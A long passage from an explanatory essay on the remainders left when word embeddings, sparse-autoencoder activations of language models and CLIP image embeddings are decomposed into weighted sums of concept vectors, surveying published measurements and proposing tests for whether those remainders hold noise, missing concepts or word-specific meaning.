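The static embedding of "apple" is the same in every sentence, so context can't clarify the remainder, the part of the embedding that the concepts fail to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues assume that their remainder, ε, is small, independent Gaussian noise. Arora and colleagues call theirs an error vector and make it as short as they can. Neither group reports how long the remainders are or whether they behave like noise.

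### The noise assumption

If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every entry, the probability of a remainder depends only on its length, and shorter remainders are more likely. This is the usual reason for minimising the squared length ‖x − Φα‖² when calculating weights. The bell curve is an assumption about how word vectors arise, and nobody derived it from the vectors themselves.

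The remainders that Zhang and colleagues' method produces can't exactly match noise, which has no preferred direction. If a remainder of length 2 were noise spread evenly over 300 dimensions, its dot product with any given concept vector would typically be about 2/√300, or 0.12. The penalty leaves a dot product of 0.5 with every concept in the sum, more than four times as much, so part of the remainder always points towards concepts that the sum already contains.

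Checking whether all the entries form a bell curve would be a poor test of whether remainders are just noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted the values of GloVe vectors on their ICA axes, and the histogram closely followed a bell curve even though many axes had clear meanings. Each word has only a few large values among its 300, too few to change the overall shape. A set of remainders could likewise look like noise and still contain concepts.

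### How large are the remainders?

Few figures on the remainder have been published for static embeddings, because most researchers have treated it as an error to limit. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) minimised the remainder's squared length plus a penalty, but they chose the settings by how well the resulting weights matched human ratings of word similarity, provided at least 90 per cent of the weights were zero. For GloVe, this gave 3,000 concept vectors and about 270 non-zero weights per word. Their main text gives no figure for the remainders. Across seven tasks and four kinds of embedding, the weights scored 4.2 points higher on average than the original vectors. The remainders could still contain useful information, because the improvement may come from giving a simple classifier 3,000 weights instead of 300 numbers.

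Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, found that the settings with the most coherent concepts left large remainders and produced vectors that did poorly on practical tasks. They therefore capped the average squared length of the remainders and chose the most coherent concepts within that limit. They also added random noise to the embeddings during training and made the autoencoder reproduce the clean versions. This teaches an autoencoder to ignore whatever it can't tell from noise, which may include details that belong to a single word.

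The most informative results come from Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, who used the embeddings of 3,000 ordinary words as concept vectors and added 11 directions for grammar and similar properties. A graph in the paper shows how the remainders grow as the sums get shorter. Templeton also tested the rebuilt vectors, meaning the weighted sums without the remainders, scaled to the same length as the originals:

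| FastText vectors | Non-zero weights per word | Analogies about grammar | Analogies about meaning | All analogies | Sorting questions by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 85% | 94% | 88% | 84.2% |
| Rebuilt, low penalty | 127 | 80% | 88% | 83% | 81.4% |
| Rebuilt, high penalty | 20 | 38% | 25% | 33% | 75.8% |

A rebuilt vector differs from the original only in its scaling and in lacking the remainder. With the high penalty, putting the remainder back raises accuracy on analogies from 33 to 88 per cent. Independent noise couldn't do that, so these remainders must contain information about the words. Templeton points out that analogies are a strict test, because a small shift can turn a correct answer into a neighbouring word. But the rebuilt vectors also did worse at sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for, which doesn't depend on hitting one exact word.

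The high penalty leaves about nine ordinary concepts per word besides the 11 special directions, which is close to the minimum for "apple". But the remainders under this penalty are probably larger than those of Zhang and colleagues. By the printed formulas, a concept at right angles to the others loses 0.175 of the word vector's length under Templeton's high penalty and 0.05 under the low one. Under Zhang and colleagues' penalty of 0.5, it loses about 0.07 of the average length. They also learned their concept vectors to fit the vocabulary, so the comparison is rough.

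Two other sets of figures measure how far a word's embedding is from a combination of its senses, not from a sum of learned concepts, so they aren't remainders. Arora and colleagues report relative errors of 0.29 to 0.67 for their merged words. For real ambiguous words, up to 42 to 48 per cent of the squared length lies outside the span of their WordNet senses.

### Weight that the penalty removed

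Recalculating the weights of the selected concepts without the penalty, as described earlier, shows how much of the remainder comes from shrinkage. Any remainder left after the recalculation has some other cause.

Recovering concepts that the penalty removed altogether requires lowering the penalty. Templeton's two penalty settings use the same dictionary, so the rise from 33 to 83 per cent on analogies with the lower penalty comes entirely from concept vectors that were already available. In this case, most of the missing information was in the remainder because of the penalty, not because the dictionary lacked the vectors to express it.

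The recovered weights may not mean much individually. With 127 vectors to combine, a program can reproduce much of a 300-number list whether or not each concept is related to the word. Even at the high penalty, the sum for "Coulson" includes 0.074 "oats" and −0.013 "tango". Its largest term, 0.85 "hacking", makes more sense, presumably because of Andy Coulson, a British newspaper editor jailed over phone hacking.

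### Concepts missing from the dictionary

As the earlier example showed, a dictionary without "dessert" leaves part of a word's dessert meaning in the remainder. In real data, the missing concept may be one nobody expects. Zhang and colleagues found that the vector for "so" contains a "German" concept, whose strongest words include "doch", "aber" and "schön". The web text used to train the vectors evidently contains some German, and "so" is also a German word. With a smaller dictionary, this part of "so" might have ended up in the remainder, where a reader expecting only English would probably have taken it for noise.

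Enlarging the dictionary can test whether a remainder holds missing concepts, but the result needs a baseline, because a larger dictionary can shorten any remainder, even one that is noise. Among 1,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the closest to a vector of pure noise has a cosine of about 0.19 with it, and the ten closest together reproduce roughly a fifth of its squared length. The new concept vectors therefore have to shorten the remainder more than the same number of random vectors would. They should also do this for words that were not used to learn them.

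One can also test whether the remainders are noise by learning a second dictionary from the remainders of half the vocabulary and applying it to those of the other half. If they are noise, the learned vectors should do no better on the second half than random vectors with the same overall spread. If the first dictionary lacked, say, a concept for orchards and cider-making, the remainders of "apple", "cider" and "orchard" would point in a similar direction, and the second dictionary could learn that direction.

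ICA offers a similar test, because it looks for non-Gaussian directions and pure Gaussian noise has none. The test would be to run ICA on the remainders and on artificial Gaussian noise of the same size, then compare the most non-Gaussian directions found in each.

Zhang and colleagues report none of these tests. The agreement between Arora and colleagues' runs doesn't rule out missed concepts either, because every run might miss the same ones.

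### The difference between an apple and a pear

A dictionary of 1,000 concepts has to describe hundreds of thousands of words. There are more than 10²¹ ways to choose nine concepts out of 1,000, enough to give each word its own combination, but similar words tend to use the same concepts with similar weights. "Pear" and "peach" may both consist of "fruit", "dessert", "organism" and some grammatical concepts, in which case their remainders may hold most of the difference between them.

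One of Templeton's randomly chosen examples shows this well. Leaving out grammar and the other special directions, the sum for "1978" is

1978 = 0.97 "1970s" + 0.039 "seventies" + 0.026 "contends"

None of the weighted concepts for 1978 obviously distinguishes it from 1977. The weights for the two years may differ slightly, but the remainder must contain any other information the embedding has about the specific year.

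The analogy scores suggest the same thing. With the high penalty, accuracy fell by 69 points on questions about meaning and by 47 on questions about grammar. Many of the questions about meaning ask for a particular country or capital, so knowing the right category isn't enough. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because Templeton didn't apply the penalty to the directions for grammar.

One could test for such detail by comparing remainders across two sets of embeddings trained on different texts. A single set is not enough, because even random noise would give every word a different remainder. If the remainder of "apple" in the first set is closer to the remainder of "apple" in the second than to that of any other word in the second, it contains something specific to "apple" that can be learned from both texts.

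The two spaces have to be aligned first, because separate training runs orient the same words differently. When Arora and colleagues compared word2vec vectors from two runs, they aligned them with a linear map learned from the words that the experiment hadn't changed. For remainders, one would learn a rotation from other words and use the same dictionary, rotated to match, for both sets.

The neighbours of a remainder show what kind of detail it contains. If the remainder of "apple" lies close to those of "cider" and "orchard", the dictionary may lack a concept the three words share. If the remainder is consistently similar across texts but has no sensible neighbours, the detail probably belongs to "apple" alone, and a concept vector for it would be little more than a copy of the word. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues report looking at the neighbours of remainders.

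### Frequency, grammar and what all words share

Some of what a word vector contains is not specific to that word. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a large common vector in every set of embeddings they examined. In a set of GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, the vectors had an average length of 8.30, and their mean vector had a length of 3.15. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the mean vector would be close to zero.

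After subtracting the average, Mu and Viswanath found that much of the remaining squared length of most words lay in about 8 of the 300 dimensions. The two strongest of these directions were clearly related to how often a word occurs. They proposed removing all of this in three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most.
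3. Remove the part of each vector that lies along the top few of them, about one for every 100 dimensions.

This is the opposite of the usual way to remove noise, which drops the weakest directions. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) justifies it on the grounds that how often a word occurs arguably has little to do with what it means. The results mostly support this. On a scale of 100, the match between GloVe similarities and human ratings rose from 46.4 to 52.0 on a test of rare words, and from 40.8 to 45.0 on SimLex, a test of strict similarity. Mu and Viswanath write that all seven of their similarity tests improved, but their table shows a fall from 77.0 to 74.4 for GloVe on the oldest one. Frequency may be partly related to meaning, since technical terms, for example, tend to be rare.

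The shared directions also conflict with the theory of Arora and colleagues, in which the number Z_c shouldn't depend on the direction of the topic. Among the directions Mu and Viswanath checked for GloVe, the smallest Z_c was 6.5 per cent of the largest. After the three steps, it was 60 per cent.

Most of a shared vector should end up in the weighted sum. Since every word's embedding contains it, the program can shorten all the remainders by learning a concept vector for it, or by tilting many concept vectors slightly towards it. The concepts for rare or frequent words in Zhang and colleagues' dictionary evidently capture some of the frequency information. But the penalty still leaves a little of the shared vector in the remainders. If every word used the same concept for it, every remainder would have a dot product of 0.5 with that concept's vector.

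Averaging the remainders would reveal any offset they share. With 30,000 words and remainders of length 2, independent noise would average out to a vector of length about 0.01, so an average of length 0.5 would be far too large to be chance. Principal component analysis could find dominant directions in the remainders. For pure noise, the variance along each of the 300 components should lie between about 0.8 and 1.2 times the average, so a component with five times the average variance would indicate a pattern that many words share. To check whether the remainders hold information about word frequency, one could predict them from the logarithm of each word's frequency and test the predictions on new words.

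The remainder should be checked separately for grammar. In early experiments, Templeton found that grammar was spread over many concept vectors, which also contained ordinary meaning. Templeton used the 11 special directions to separate the two. One is the strongest component of the 30,000 most frequent words, another is the average of all capitalised words, and others are averages for nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The direction for plurals is the average difference between singular and plural in about 50 pairs of words. Templeton removed these directions from the other concept vectors. Half of those vectors lost less than a fifth of their length, and none lost more than half. The same directions can be used to test finished remainders. If they reliably separate plurals from singulars among new words, grammar has leaked into the remainder.

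### Noise from the training text

The remainder inevitably holds some real noise because GloVe learns from counts, and small counts are unreliable. If "quince" occurs near "jelly" three times in one collection of texts, it might occur once or six times in another of the same size. The vector for "quince" fits this chance variation along with the regular pattern. Concept vectors learned from many words won't reproduce most of the variation, so it goes into the remainder.

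Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, developed GloVe-V to estimate how much uncertainty each word has. If one treats the neighbours' vectors and GloVe's correction terms as known, fitting a word's vector to the logarithms of its counts becomes a weighted regression with 300 unknowns. Standard regression theory then gives the covariance of the result:

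C = σ² (Σ f(X_j) u_j u_jᵀ)⁻¹

The sum runs over every word j that occurs near the given word. X_j is the co-occurrence count, and u_j is the neighbour's vector. The function f reduces the influence of pairs that occur fewer than 100 times, and u_j u_jᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of u_j. σ² measures how badly the word's vector fits its counts. More neighbours make the sum larger and C smaller. Four times as many neighbours of the same kind would halve the uncertainty in each entry of the word's vector.

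Vallebueno and colleagues applied this to 300-number word vectors trained on twentieth-century American texts. The positions of frequent words such as "she" and "large" were much more certain than those of "rigs" and "illumination". Because of this uncertainty, they could not establish whether "surgeon" or "dentist", both fairly ordinary words, is closer to "doctor". If the two were equally close, a difference at least as large as the one they measured would arise about 10% of the time (p = 0.10).

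Their method can help judge the size of a remainder, although they didn't decompose the vectors into concepts. The diagonal of C contains the variances of the 300 entries, and their sum is the squared length that this kind of noise should have on average. Suppose this sum is 0.4 for "apple" and the squared length of the remainder is 4. Noise from sparse counts would then explain at most about a tenth of the remainder. If the two numbers were similar, there would be little reason to look for hidden meaning in the remainder.

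GloVe-V works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, this excluded 64 per cent of the words at 300 dimensions but only 4 per cent at 50. The method also needs the original co-occurrence counts. Standard GloVe adds a word's two vectors together at the end of training, while GloVe-V gives the uncertainty of only one of them. Vallebueno and colleagues released variances for their American texts, but these texts end in 1999, eight years before the first iPhone. Anyone studying the "apple" in the printed line would have to train new vectors on more recent text and keep the counts.

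GloVe-V also treats the collection of texts as fixed. If most mentions of Apple the company came from a few long computer manuals, the counts would be large, but a different choice of documents could change them completely. Resampling the documents and retraining captures this kind of uncertainty, though it takes far more computation. Vallebueno and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,600 pairs of words and found that neither can replace the other. Resampling can underestimate the uncertainty for a rare word if many documents use it in the same way, because its counts are then similar in every new sample, though still very small.

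A simple way to estimate how much of a remainder is noise is to split the documents in half at random and train embeddings on each half. Suppose the remainder of "apple" consists of a stable part p, which is the same in both halves, and noise that is independent between them. The dot product of the two remainders is then ‖p‖² on average, because the noise cancels out. If both remainders have length 2 and their dot product is 3, the stable part makes up about three quarters of the squared length of 4. An average over many words would be more reliable than the result for one word. Because each half contains only half the text, this method somewhat overestimates the noise in embeddings trained on all the documents.

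A stable remainder isn't necessarily meaningful. The penalty shrinks the same concepts in both halves, and a missing concept is missing from both. The test only identifies what would recur in another text.

### Patterns that a weighted sum can't reproduce

A word vector may also contain structure that a short sum of fixed directions reproduces badly, however good the dictionary is. Ambiguous words should have some of it because GloVe uses a logarithm, which makes the right weight for a sense vary from one neighbouring word to another. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of the uses of "apple" mean the fruit, a weight of 0.74 on the fruit sense would give the merged word the right PMI with "pie", 3.4. For a neighbour that occurs only 10 times more often than chance near the fruit sense and 3 times more often than chance near the merged word, the PMIs are 2.3 and 1.1, and the right weight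 would be 0.48.

No single weight fits both neighbours. A compromise weight of 0.6 gives 2.8 for "pie" instead of 3.4, and 1.4 for the weaker neighbour instead of 1.1. The sum is too low for the words most typical of fruit and too high for the less typical ones. Other concept vectors can account for part of this error, and the remainder holds the rest.

The remainder might also hold a word's position in a sequence. For example, the years from 1970 to 1979 could lie along a curve, with each year close to the ones before and after it. A dictionary with one vector for the 1970s can represent only the middle of the curve, so each year's position along it would be in the remainder. If the remainders of these ten words were in chronological order, that would be good evidence for such a curve.

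A more general test is to predict the remainders from the concept weights, first with a linear model, which can pick up simple faults in the dictionary. A second model then adds products of two weights, such as "fruit" times "mobile&IT", or uses a small neural network. If the second model predicts the remainders of new words better, the remainder depends on how concepts combine. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues report such an experiment.

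### Examining the remainder of "apple"

Tests for mechanical causes and noise should come before interpretation, because people are good at finding themes in lists of words.

1. Choose a large, recent collection of texts, split its documents in half and train GloVe on the whole and on each half. Keep the counts and the separate word vectors. Learn a dictionary from the full set, rotate each half's vectors to match it, and use this dictionary for all three.
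2. Recalculate the weights of the selected concepts without the penalty. If the remainder of "apple" nearly disappears, it consisted of concepts already in the sum.
3. Look for unused concepts that have a high dot product with the new remainder, then repeat the decomposition with a lower penalty and a newly learned dictionary. If "business" now appears in "apple", and does so in several runs, the penalty had hidden it.
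4. Subtract the average remainder of all words and any dominant directions, and check for frequency and grammar. If little is left, the remainder of "apple" was mostly something that other words share.
5. Compare what is left in the two halves. A cosine near zero means that another text would give a different remainder, so there is nothing stable to interpret. A high cosine justifies going on. The variances from GloVe-V show how much of the instability comes from small counts.
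6. Learn a second dictionary from the remainders of other words. If one of its vectors fits "apple" in both halves, and also fits a recognisable group such as "cider" and "orchard", the first dictionary lacked a concept.
7. Test whether combinations of weights predict the rest. If they do, a longer list of concepts may not be the best way to describe it.
8. Check whether what is still left identifies "apple" across the two halves. If it does, it is probably detail specific to the word. If it doesn't, the cause remains unknown.

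The length of the remainder isn't enough to tell what it holds. A word embedding of average length, 7.2, might have a remainder of length 2, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the embedding's squared length. The penalty could leave a remainder of this length by reducing the weights of sixteen concepts at right angles to each other by 0.5 each. Random errors of about 0.12 in each of the 300 entries could also produce it, as could a single missing concept with a weight of 2. Only in the last case would the remainder contain a meaning that the dictionary can't express.

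## What has been found in the remainders of larger models?

A language model computes a new vector for every token in its input, so researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of remainders from one model and look for patterns. They can also replace the model's vectors with the weighted sums alone and see how its predictions change. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did both in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where "dark matter" means whatever an autoencoder fails to reproduce.

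Earlier measurements suggested that remainders shrink as dictionaries grow but level off above zero. To find out what was left, Engels and colleagues studied 329 public autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 vectors from a large mixed collection of text.

### Predicting the remainder from the vector

Engels and colleagues looked for a fixed table of numbers, B, that turns a vector x into its remainder:

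ε ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 vectors and tested it on the other 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, B predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the remainders. A similar formula predicted the remainder's squared length much better, with a reported range of 70 to 95 per cent, although the results by layer are lower in the first and last few layers.

In the earlier four-dimensional example, all the concept vectors are zero in the fourth entry, so under least squares the remainder of any vector is its fourth entry. A table that keeps this entry and sets the others to zero predicts every remainder exactly.

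A penalty on weight produces a different kind of error, which isn't proportional to the amount of a concept in the vector. With λ = 0.5, a vector with 0.4 of "technology" leaves all 0.4 in the remainder, while vectors with 2 or 4 each leave 0.5. No single multiplier fits all three cases, so a table can predict this error only roughly.

A predictable remainder isn't necessarily meaningful. The fourth entry in the example could hold a missing concept, such as music, or random noise, and the table would predict it either way because the vector contains it. If the dictionary were empty, the remainder would be the whole vector, and the table would predict it perfectly. In the experiments, the table predicted less of the remainder when the dictionary was larger or more concepts were active.

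Shrinkage could also have explained the predictable error, since the weighted sums were about 10 per cent shorter than the original vectors. If the table only corrected for shrinkage, its predictions would point in the same direction as the original vectors. The cosine between them was only about 0.5, so most of the predictable error had another cause.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx, linear error and the rest of the remainder nonlinear error. They compared autoencoders of different sizes that used about 60 concepts per vector. As the dictionary grew, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell slightly in other layers. The nonlinear error did shrink when the autoencoders could use more concepts per vector.

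They suggest that a remainder has three ingredients:

- concepts that the dictionary lacks
- a dense component, meaning anything that a few directions can't represent, such as noise
- introduced error, which arises when the autoencoder gets the weights or directions of its own concepts wrong.

Their hypothesis is that linear error consists mostly of missing concepts and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

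One test of this hypothesis uses the squared length again. If concept vectors are at right angles, the squared length of their weighted sum is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose "fruit" always has a weight of 3 when it is present. It then contributes 9, which is 3 times its weight, so a linear formula is exact. If the weight varies between 2 and 4, the same formula gives 6 and 12 instead of 4 and 16, a fair approximation. A linear formula should therefore predict the squared length of a vector made of a few nearly independent concepts. It did so almost perfectly for the original vectors. It also worked clearly better for linear error than for nonlinear error, as one would expect if linear error contained more missing concepts.

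They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, using one whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The new autoencoders left 54 per cent of the variance of the linear error unexplained and 59 per cent of the nonlinear error's. This is a modest difference for two parts that are supposed to be fundamentally different. The 41 per cent of the nonlinear error that was reproduced also suggests that this error isn't just evenly spread noise. A random dictionary could have reproduced only about 15 per cent of such noise in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, assuming the second autoencoder chose about 60 concepts out of 16,000, as the original one did.

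A language model then described the new concepts and predicted where they would be active. Its predictions scored about 5 points higher for the concepts from linear error. Such scores are a weak guide, however, because in the tests in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, autoencoders often scored about as well on models with random parameters as on trained ones.

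In the last test, Engels and colleagues replaced the original vector with the weighted sum, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured the effect on Gemma's predictions. Each part restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have had a slight advantage. The model therefore uses the nonlinear error too, even if no dictionary of this kind can express it well.

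### What causes the nonlinear error?

The one-pass encoder may cause part of the remainder, since it can't calculate the best weights for overlapping concepts. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, while keeping the dictionary and the number of active concepts the same. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. That error did shrink when more concepts could be active, so the limit on their number may be a larger cause of it than the encoder's choice of weights.

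Autoencoder outputs from the preceding attention and neural-network steps predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. The weighted sum for the same vector predicted 50 per cent, but this figure is hard to interpret because the remainder is defined by subtracting that sum from the vector.

Engels and colleagues checked their three ingredients on data with known errors. They used the weighted sums from an autoencoder as new vectors and ran these through the autoencoder again. They removed some concepts from the dictionary and added noise either to the vectors, to imitate the dense component, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. The correlation between their estimates and the true amounts was 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error.

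But the method failed when the data was built from random directions instead. Even without noise, the estimate of the nonlinear part changed with the number of missing concepts, though it should have stayed the same. The split therefore works if the true concepts are arranged like those in the autoencoder's dictionary. That is a significant assumption, given how often autoencoders fail to find the true concepts in artificial data.

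### Is losing the remainder worse than a random change?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that leaving out the remainder disturbed GPT-2's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the vector equally far in a random direction, depending on the layer. This suggested that autoencoders were losing something especially important.

The comparison has a weakness, which Gurnee also pointed out. A language model's vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random change is spread evenly over all of them. If only 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions affected its predictions, a random change of length 10 would have a length of only about 3.6 in those dimensions. An error of length 10 that lay entirely within them would worsen the predictions far more, even if it were not unusual in any other way.

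Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer baseline. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried generating random vectors with the same average and spread as real ones, then moving the original vector towards one of them. But this also subtracts some of the original vector, which is harmful in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random vectors, both unrelated to the original.

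With this baseline, the gap nearly vanished in layer 6, the layer they focused on. In other layers, the baseline generally came closer to the autoencoder's error than evenly spread noise did, but results varied considerably. Engels and colleagues write that the follow-ups made the effect disappear, which overstates the result for the model as a whole.

Lee and Heimersheim got similar results when they used the difference between two real vectors. If vectors are sums of concepts, so is their difference, though some of the weights are negative. The remainder's effect on predictions is therefore about what we would expect if it were made of ordinary concepts. Any other error with the same spread could have this effect, so the experiment doesn't identify what the remainder contains.

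Lee and Heimersheim also tested "end-to-end" autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. These leave long remainders that have little effect on the predictions. When the researchers extended the remainders further, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. A long remainder can therefore affect the predictions less than a short one in a direction to which the model is more sensitive.

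Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial vectors from an autoencoder's concepts. These behaved more like real vectors when their concepts had realistic statistics and similarities. However, real vectors are surrounded by a plateau where small changes hardly affect GPT-2's predictions, and the artificial vectors had no such plateau. Either the concepts in real vectors combine in ways that were missing from the artificial ones, or something outside the dictionary contributes to the plateau.

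### A dictionary for medical text

If missing concepts cause the linear error, a dictionary that covers a narrower subject should leave less of it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training autoencoders for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers. They compared these with autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which cover text of all kinds.

The medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance at the same number of active concepts. Their remainders were smaller and harder to predict with a linear table. The autoencoders also had concepts for subjects such as glandular fever, taste and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope concepts that O'Neill and his co-authors list for comparison include the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

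This supports the idea that general dictionaries lack specialised concepts, but the comparison favours the medical autoencoders. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples come from one collection of entrance exam questions, so the text is repetitive as well as specialised. The autoencoders were also trained on 49 million tokens from a collection of roughly 50 million, which leaves little unseen text to test them on.

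It is also unclear whether the nonlinear error shrank. The paper describes the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but reports higher values on a measure of nonlinear error. This measure is defined as a share of the whole vector's variance, so the nonlinear error may have grown while the total error fell.

For word embeddings, the equivalent would be a dictionary learned only from food words. It might have separate concepts for orchards, cider and apple varieties, and so explain more of the fruit meaning of "apple". But the vector for "apple" also encodes the company, which a food dictionary couldn't represent, so the total remainder might grow. One would have to compare the remainders from the food dictionary and a general dictionary direction by direction.

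### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may be curves or surfaces rather than single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied vectors from the 19th layer of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as an age, a temperature or a day of the week. These vectors lay along smooth curves or surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a further dimension.

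The model seems to use these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved a vector from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

A circle lies in a plane, so three well-placed concept vectors with non-negative weights can reproduce every point on it. But the autoencoders that Bhalla, Fel and their co-authors trained spread each shape over more concept vectors than it had dimensions, and most of these vectors were active on only part of the shape. On the curve representing years, some concept vectors were active for a particular decade, and others were active once every ten years, for a particular last digit. Any one of these concepts would give a poor idea of the whole curve.

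The study examines the weighted sums, not the remainders, but a small example shows how a curve could produce nonlinear error. The points in this example lie on a circle of radius 1, the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each point can use only one concept. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no remainder, but the point halfway between them on the circle, (0.71, 0.71), has a remainder of length 0.71. A table that correctly predicts zero for the first two points must also predict zero for any mixture of them, so it misses the third point's entire remainder.

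Allowing two concepts per point would remove this error, which agrees with the finding that nonlinear error shrinks when more concepts can be active. In this example, more concept vectors would also reduce the error. With a third vector at the halfway point, the largest remainder between (1, 0) and (0, 1) falls to 0.38. But in the middle layers of Gemma, larger dictionaries didn't reduce the nonlinear error, so curves can be at most part of the explanation.

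### SpLiCE: pictures as sums of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim about what a remainder holds. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, they decomposed the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. Each image embedding is a vector of 512 numbers. The concept vectors are CLIP's embeddings of 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from image captions. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates and phrases whose embedding was close to the average of their two words' embeddings.

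Images and text occupy different regions of CLIP's embedding space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean concept vector from each concept vector. It then finds non-negative concept weights with an L1 penalty, adds the mean image embedding back to the weighted sum, and rescales the result to length 1. Bhalla and colleagues recommend using about 10 to 30 concepts per image.

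Like Zhang and colleagues, they ruled out negative weights. In CLIP, even clear opposites don't behave like positive and negative versions of one concept. Across 71 pairs of opposites, the average cosine was 0.72, or 0.14 after subtracting the average concept. Vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine of −1.

The concepts often add up to a sensible description. The dictionary has no entry for curly-coated retrievers, for example, but the embeddings of their pictures consist largely of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

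To see how much information the sums preserve, Bhalla and colleagues had CLIP classify pictures without further training. It compares a picture's embedding with the embedding of "A photo of a ..." for every possible class and picks the closest. They repeated this with sums of 20 to 35 concepts in place of the original embeddings:

| Set of pictures | Accuracy with the original embedding | Accuracy with the weighted sum |
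|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The sums of word concepts keep most of the classification accuracy, but they aren't close to the original embeddings. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than that of sums made from 15,000 random vectors, which did far worse at classification. Bhalla and colleagues infer that CLIP's embeddings contain both the meaning of a picture and "non-semantic" noise. On this view, the word concepts capture the meaning and leave the noise in the remainder.

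### Is the remainder really free of meaning?

A sum of word concepts and a sum of random vectors can be equally far from the original embedding but preserve very different amounts of useful information. This is good evidence that the word concepts capture something that random vectors don't, but it doesn't show that the remainder has no meaning.

A classification test can reveal lost information only if the classification depends on that information. Suppose a picture shows three bruised apples on a wooden table, and the possible answers are "apple", "dog" and "car". The answer will be correct even if the number of apples, the bruises and the table are all left in the remainder. Similarly, a test of the decade alone would have revealed nothing missing from the earlier word equation for "1978".

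On harder tests, the weighted concepts miss some meaning. On VOC 2007, the error rate roughly doubles, from 8 to 17 per cent. ImageNet, a large set of pictures, has many classes for particular species and breeds, such as the red-breasted merganser and the American Staffordshire terrier. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, accuracy rose significantly, so the remainder must have contained some semantic information about these animals.

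Matching pictures with captions is another useful test, because captions describe more than one object. The word dictionary did best with few concepts, but with more than 30, dictionaries learned from the pictures were slightly better at finding the right picture for a caption. They evidently captured some meaning that the word dictionary missed.

The penalty probably leaves more in the remainder. Bhalla and colleagues typically set λ between 0.2 and 0.3, for embeddings of length 1. At λ = 0.2, ten concepts at right angles to all the others, each with a dot product of 0.19 with the embedding, would go into the remainder, even though together they would make up 36 per cent of the embedding's squared length. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 concepts per picture, ImageNet accuracy returned to the original 0.552, but a sum of 512 concepts is no longer a short description.

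Part of the gap may come from how CLIP combines things. Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The weights were close to a half each, as one would hope, but the average cosine between the sum and the actual embedding was only about 0.76. This means that more than 40 per cent of the squared length lay outside the sum, although the two pictures supplied all the content. The rest could reflect the pictures' size and arrangement. Arrangement can carry meaning, such as whether a cup is on a book or under it.

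The boundary between meaning and noise is also unclear. Bhalla and colleagues give lighting and camera orientation as examples of non-semantic properties, but their decompositions include "macro shot" for a close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a picture without colour. Whether such a property ends up in the sum or the remainder depends partly on how often people mention it in captions.

A more direct test would be to train classifiers on the remainders to predict the number of objects, their positions, or the breed of a dog. If the classifiers did no better than chance on new pictures, the claim would be much stronger.

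One of the paper's own experiments could also be extended to test the remainders. To remove information about glasses from pictures of faces, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender hardly changed. They used only the weighted sums, without the remainders. If adding the original remainders back raised the accuracy for glasses again, the remainders would have to contain information about glasses.

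### Trying these tests on word embeddings

The linear prediction test is easy to repeat for GloVe. The table is 300 by 300, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words is more than enough to fit it and test it on new words. It would make sense to correct the shrinkage first. If the table then predicted most of the remainder, the dictionary would be missing whole directions of the space. The earlier tests for noise would still be necessary.

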